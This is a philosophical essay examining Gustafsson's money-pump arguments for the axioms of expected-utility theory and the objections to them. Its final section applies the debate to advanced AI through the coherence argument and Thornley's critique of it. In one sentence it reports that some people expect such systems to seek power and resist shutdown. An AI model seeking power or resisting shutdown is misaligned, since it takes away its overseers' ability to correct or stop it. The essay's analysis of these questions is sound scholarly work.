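The resolute candidate and one who follows backward induction both end up as full professors, but the second has $20 less. David Gauthier argued along these lines that people have reason to keep to a plan if it leaves them better off than they would have been without it. Gustafsson replies that this is only a reason to make the plan. When the dean offers the assistant professorship, the candidate has already avoided paying the $20 and just has to choose between two posts. Refusing the one they prefer seems irrational if their preference already reflects everything they care about.

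Perhaps making the plan changes the candidate's preferences, so that they no longer want the assistant professorship. Gustafsson counts this as a success for the money-pump argument, because the candidate has had to give up their cyclic preferences to avoid exploitation. Or perhaps the plan makes them unable to accept the offer. But then the candidate has an option that wasn't in the original problem, and an exploiter could make that option too expensive to be worth taking.

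A more promising idea is that the candidate cares about keeping to plans, or about not being exploited. Mark Machina has an example in which the past seems to matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one herself. Abigail wins the toss, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat. Gustafsson agrees that this is reasonable, but only because giving the treat to Benjamin would now be unfair, which makes it a different outcome. He thinks it is irrational to care about a plan merely because one made it.

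He acknowledges that this goes beyond purely formal decision theory, since it restricts what people may care about. This restriction also makes the argument less persuasive to anyone who thinks keeping one's resolutions has value in itself. The dispute is then about which concerns are reasonable, which the threat of exploitation can't settle.

In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) argues that money-pump arguments switch between two standards of success. If success means satisfying one's preferences over outcomes, it makes sense to follow those preferences at every step, but then the arguments don't show that being pumped is a failure. If success means satisfying more basic desires, such as the desire for money, being pumped often is a failure. But then the agent needn't always follow their preferences, and can stop the pump by ignoring them at the crucial moment. Thoma concludes that the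 standard axioms bind only agents who want their choice dispositions to be stable over time and across situations.

In a related objection published in 2020, Thoma argues that backward induction makes sense if agents aim at each moment for the best of what is still available, while criticizing the final result makes sense if their aim depends on what was available at the start. Gustafsson replies that agents can be held to both standards, because expected-utility maximizers never face a conflict between them. He takes any such conflict to show that the agent's preferences are irrational. His reply shows that the two standards are compatible, but someone who accepts only one of them could still ask why they should accept the other.

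### How much does a rare situation matter?

Gustafsson thinks it is irrelevant that most people will never meet a dean like this one, because preferences that force someone to be irrational in one possible situation are irrational in all of them. He compares this to the idea that there is no moral luck, since whether people are rational shouldn't depend on the situation they happen to be in. So it is no objection that pumps are rare, that cyclic preferences sometimes have good effects, or that people in experiments don't let exploiters pump them repeatedly. If those people escape by revising their preferences, he says, they seem to have learned the lesson of the argument.

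The situation does have to be possible, though. Maurice, who thinks it cowardly to stay at home instead of climbing, might prefer mountaineering to "staying at home when the only alternative is Rome". Nobody could offer him that choice, because if mountaineering were on offer, Rome wouldn't be the only alternative. Gustafsson replies that Maurice can reasonably care about cowardice but not about the list of alternatives as such. An exploiter could offer him "staying at home without being a coward" instead of mountaineering.

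An economist or an engineer is more likely to ask whether an agent will actually lose money, and how much. That depends on how often pumps occur and whether exploiters compete, since competition would lower the price, as Etchart-Vincent suggests. Changing one's preferences also means giving up something one cares about, which could be worse than occasionally losing $20. Gustafsson says his argument isn't meant to show that acyclic preferences are useful.

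### Completeness

After acyclicity, Gustafsson turns to completeness, which he needs for most of his later arguments. An agent who has no view about two options, and so violates completeness, has a preferential gap between them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album in *There are no coherence theorems*. Someone indifferent between them would prefer the egg if it came with an extra dollar, but someone with a preferential gap might still have no preference.

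Suppose this person owns the egg. They could swap it for the album, then trade the album and $1 for the egg. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but together they cost $1. But the person doesn't have to make the second swap, and if they don't, the exploiter has only traded an album for an egg.

Gustafsson uses these two swaps to argue for a rule of caution: you shouldn't give up an option if doing so might leave you with a worse version of it and can't lead to anything you prefer to that worse version. He reasons that making both swaps is irrational, so at least one must be irrational. It can't be the second, because by then the choice is between the album and the egg minus $1, and the owner prefers neither, so it must be the first. Whether the first swap was rational can't depend on what the owner does later, so it is irrational even if they then keep the album.

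The exploiter can take advantage of this rule by making the egg's owner up to four offers. Trading ends as soon as the owner accepts one.

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

At the fourth offer, the owner might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer therefore risks paying $1 for an album they could have had for free, so they would accept it. At the second offer, they are effectively choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album, and might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks paying $2 for the egg instead of $1, and can't lead to anything they prefer to the egg minus $1. So they pay the $1, though they could have kept the egg for free.

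The weak point of Gustafsson's argument is the rule of caution. The owner could plan to keep the egg and then refuse all four offers without ever acting against a preference. Gustafsson concedes that his argument would fail if rationality required people to keep to a plan whenever they don't prefer to abandon it, but he sees no such requirement. For example, the owner's only reason for not planning to pay $1 for the album was presumably that they could get it for free, and by the fourth offer they no longer can.

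But the owner only has to know that they won't abandon the plan, not think that abandoning it would be irrational. Gustafsson says the rule applies even then, since his argument for it assumes nothing about what the owner expects to do. That is hard to believe, because the owner would be paying $1 to protect themselves from a choice they are certain they won't make.

Rabinowicz questions whether an irrational pair of swaps must include an irrational swap. Suppose the owner is undecided between two rankings, one with the album at the top and one with it at the bottom. The first swap makes sense on one ranking and the second swap on the other, but making both is a mistake on either ranking. Gustafsson answers that if neither swap is irrational when the owner makes it, a rule against making both can't guide the owner at any point.

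### Transitivity

Completeness matters for transitivity because some people violate transitivity by not comparing two options at all. Someone might like X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, but have no view about how X compares with Z. If Gustafsson's argument for completeness fails, he has no money pump against this pattern.

Other violations involve neither gaps nor cycles of strict preference. For example, a coffee drinker who cares only about taste might be able to taste a difference of two lumps of sugar but not of one. They prefer three lumps to one, but are indifferent between two lumps and either one or three. The Upfront Money Pump doesn't work on them because it requires a strict preference at every step.

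Gustafsson can create a cycle by adding small payments. If the drinker is indifferent between two cups, charging 1 cent for one of them should make the drinker choose the other. So they prefer one free lump to two lumps for 1 cent, and two lumps for 1 cent to three lumps for 2 cents. If they would also pay 2 cents for three lumps instead of taking one free, their preferences form a cycle.

Gustafsson admits that this partly assumes what he is trying to prove, since the claim that a small charge breaks indifference is a special case of transitivity. A traveller might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still be indifferent if the Boston trip cost $1. Gustafsson answers that this kind of indifference behaves like a preferential gap, so a version of the pump with the egg would work on the traveller, though that pump relies on the rule of caution.

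His other approach, which he introduced in 2010, uses lotteries. Mongin calls it the most interesting attempt so far to extend the money pump beyond cycles. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and the drinker can have one of these lotteries:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| Lottery 2 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
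| Lottery 3 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

The drinker prefers the result of lottery 1 to that of lottery 2 if event 1 happens, and is indifferent between the results otherwise. By a dominance principle, they should prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2. For the same reason, they should prefer lottery 2 to lottery 3, and lottery 3 to lottery 1. These preferences form a cycle, so the Upfront Money Pump works.

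But if the three events are equally likely, every lottery gives the same chance of each cup. A drinker who judges lotteries only by their odds will be indifferent between all three, so there will be no cycle to exploit. This drinker violates the dominance principle, but that principle is a more general form of the sure-thing principle, which is one of the assumptions Cubitt and Sugden say an agent can safely break. So the argument is unlikely to persuade someone who doubts both principles.

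Without assuming completeness, Gustafsson can still argue for a condition stronger than acyclicity. This condition forbids any chain in which each option is at least as preferred as the next and the last is strictly preferred to the first. The coffee drinker violates it, but someone whose only problem is a preferential gap doesn't.

### Independence and unknown odds

Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. This violates independence, because the second pair of lotteries is the first pair mixed with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing.

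An exploiter can give this person a ticket with a two-in-three chance of reaching a coin toss for $3 million, and then offer to leave them alone for $1. If they refuse and reach the coin toss, the exploiter will offer them $1 million to give it up. They foresee that they would accept, so refusing to pay amounts to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. They prefer the original ticket minus $1 to that chance, so they pay, much as the businessman pays to have the seller's offer withdrawn.

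This version of the pump works only if mixing in a third lottery reverses the person's preference. If it only turns the preference into indifference, Gustafsson also needs the person's preferences to be complete and transitive.

Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, presents a dilemma for arguments of this kind. If people's attitudes to uncertain prospects matter in their own right, we can't show that their choices over time are irrational. If those attitudes matter only because of the outcomes they lead to, people can avoid the bad choices without adopting preferences that satisfy independence.

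Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, apply the method to people who avoid unknown odds. In one example, a patient prefers a treatment with a known 50% chance of success to either of two new treatments, even though exactly one of the new ones would work.

A simple version of their proof involves someone who would rather bet on heads than on the existence of extraterrestrial life, and would rather bet on tails than against extraterrestrial life. They are about to learn whether the questions "Is it heads?" and "Is there life?" have the same answer. If the answers match, betting on life is equivalent to betting on heads; if they differ, it is equivalent to betting on tails. Suppose that, if the answers differ, the person would like a bet on tails at least as much as a bet on heads. Then whatever they learn, they will like the bet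 on life at least as much as the bet on heads, although they now prefer the bet on heads. If they would instead prefer heads when the answers differ, the same problem arises for the bets on tails and against life.

An exploiter can use this reversal. Suppose the person holds the bet on heads minus $1 and, after hearing the news, will be able to exchange it for the bet on life with no deduction. They know they would accept, whatever the news. But before hearing it, they prefer the bet on heads minus $2 to the bet on life, so they pay another $1 to avoid both the news and the exchange. They could have kept that $1 by hearing the news and refusing the exchange.

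Elga and Gustafsson assume that the person's preferences are complete and transitive both before and after the news, and that possibilities ruled out by the news no longer affect their choices between bets. They also assume that the person would pay a little to avoid unknown odds, and chooses rationally at every point they can reach without choosing irrationally. A variant of the argument works on people who don't look ahead. But someone who resolved to keep the bet on heads whatever they heard would avoid exploitation, so the argument still depends on rejecting resolute choice. Elga and Gustafsson also note that to infer that exploitable preferences are irrational, one would have to show that suitable preferences without this sensitivity to unknown odds can't be money-pumped.

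### Continuity

The last axiom, continuity, rules out treating any risk of a terrible outcome as unacceptable, however small. Someone violates it if they prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but wouldn't accept any chance of death, even one in a trillion, to get the second bar.

If this person has two candy bars and a risk of death, they will pay a fixed sum to remove the risk, however tiny it is. The exploiter almost certainly gets paid for nothing. But the person has bought some safety, so they haven't paid for something they could have had for free. Gustafsson calls this "almost a money-pump argument" and accepts that it may be less convincing than the others.

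Gustafsson describes a rule that compares lotteries by their chances of the worst outcome and uses better outcomes only to break ties. If the agent's preferences over outcomes are complete and transitive, this rule satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity, and no pump can force a sure loss on someone who follows it. So even if all of Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms work, an agent can avoid them without maximizing expected utility.

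### Artificial agents

This question matters for a common argument about advanced AI. Its first premise is that an agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than another available strategy in some way the agent cares about and better in none. The second premise is that advanced AI systems won't follow dominated strategies. The conclusion is that they will act like expected-utility maximizers. Many people who accept this coherence argument also expect such systems to seek power and resist being shut down.

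Thornley examines the mathematical theorems often cited in support of the first step and finds that none supports it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects the four axioms to expected utility but doesn't concern losses. Dutch book arguments show that agents with certain inconsistent beliefs can lose money, but they don't restrict preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

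One commenter replied with a small theorem about an agent that puts a price on moving between any two possible worlds. If nobody can money-pump the agent, its willingness to pay can't form a cycle. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it establishes only acyclicity. The commenter agreed that putting a price on every move already assumes completeness, but thought it unfair to expect a plain-English summary to list every assumption of a theorem. The commenter thought it more important to ask why an AI system would have goals at all.

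*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) later presented a theorem for a setting where each action determines what happens next and the agent's values concern only the final state. Because this setting involves no chance, it doesn't test how an agent weighs probabilities.

Thornley also proposes that agents with preferential gaps follow a policy of never choosing an option that they prefer less than one they have already turned down. The owner of the egg could use this policy to refuse all four offers. By the fourth, they have already turned down the chance to get the album for free, so they won't pay $1 for it.

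If an agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, this policy never requires it to act against a preference. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy would make the agent act against a preference if it ruled out B, because the agent prefers A to B, and left only C, which the agent likes less than B. But then, by transitivity, the agent would prefer A to both B and C, and with foresight it would have taken A.

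In a forum comment on a similar proposal, Gustafsson objected that an agent has no reason to reject an option just because a better one used to be available. This objection again relies on decision-tree separability. The policy may be irrational, but an AI system might still follow it, and a developer who wanted a system with preferential gaps could try to train it to do so.

An agent with cyclic preferences can also protect itself by refusing to complete a pump, as the remembering agent did, but this means acting against one of its preferences. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often such situations arise and on what the agent would lose by changing its preferences instead. A system that is good at forecasting might avoid most pumps before they start.

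Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence arguments imply a push towards goal-directed behaviour, which is a weaker claim than the standard argument makes. If avoiding losses pushes AI systems towards consistency, the push is probably stronger against cycles in preferences than against gaps, since an agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself so easily. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, concludes that the argument from avoiding exploitation to maximizing expected utility fails, but that the way it fails is useful for thinking about how to model advanced AI.

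A real system may not know which offers are coming. It could turn down A and then find that every remaining option is worse than A, so Thornley's policy rules them all out. A loss in this case wouldn't show that the system's preferences were irrational, but its developers might still want to change them.
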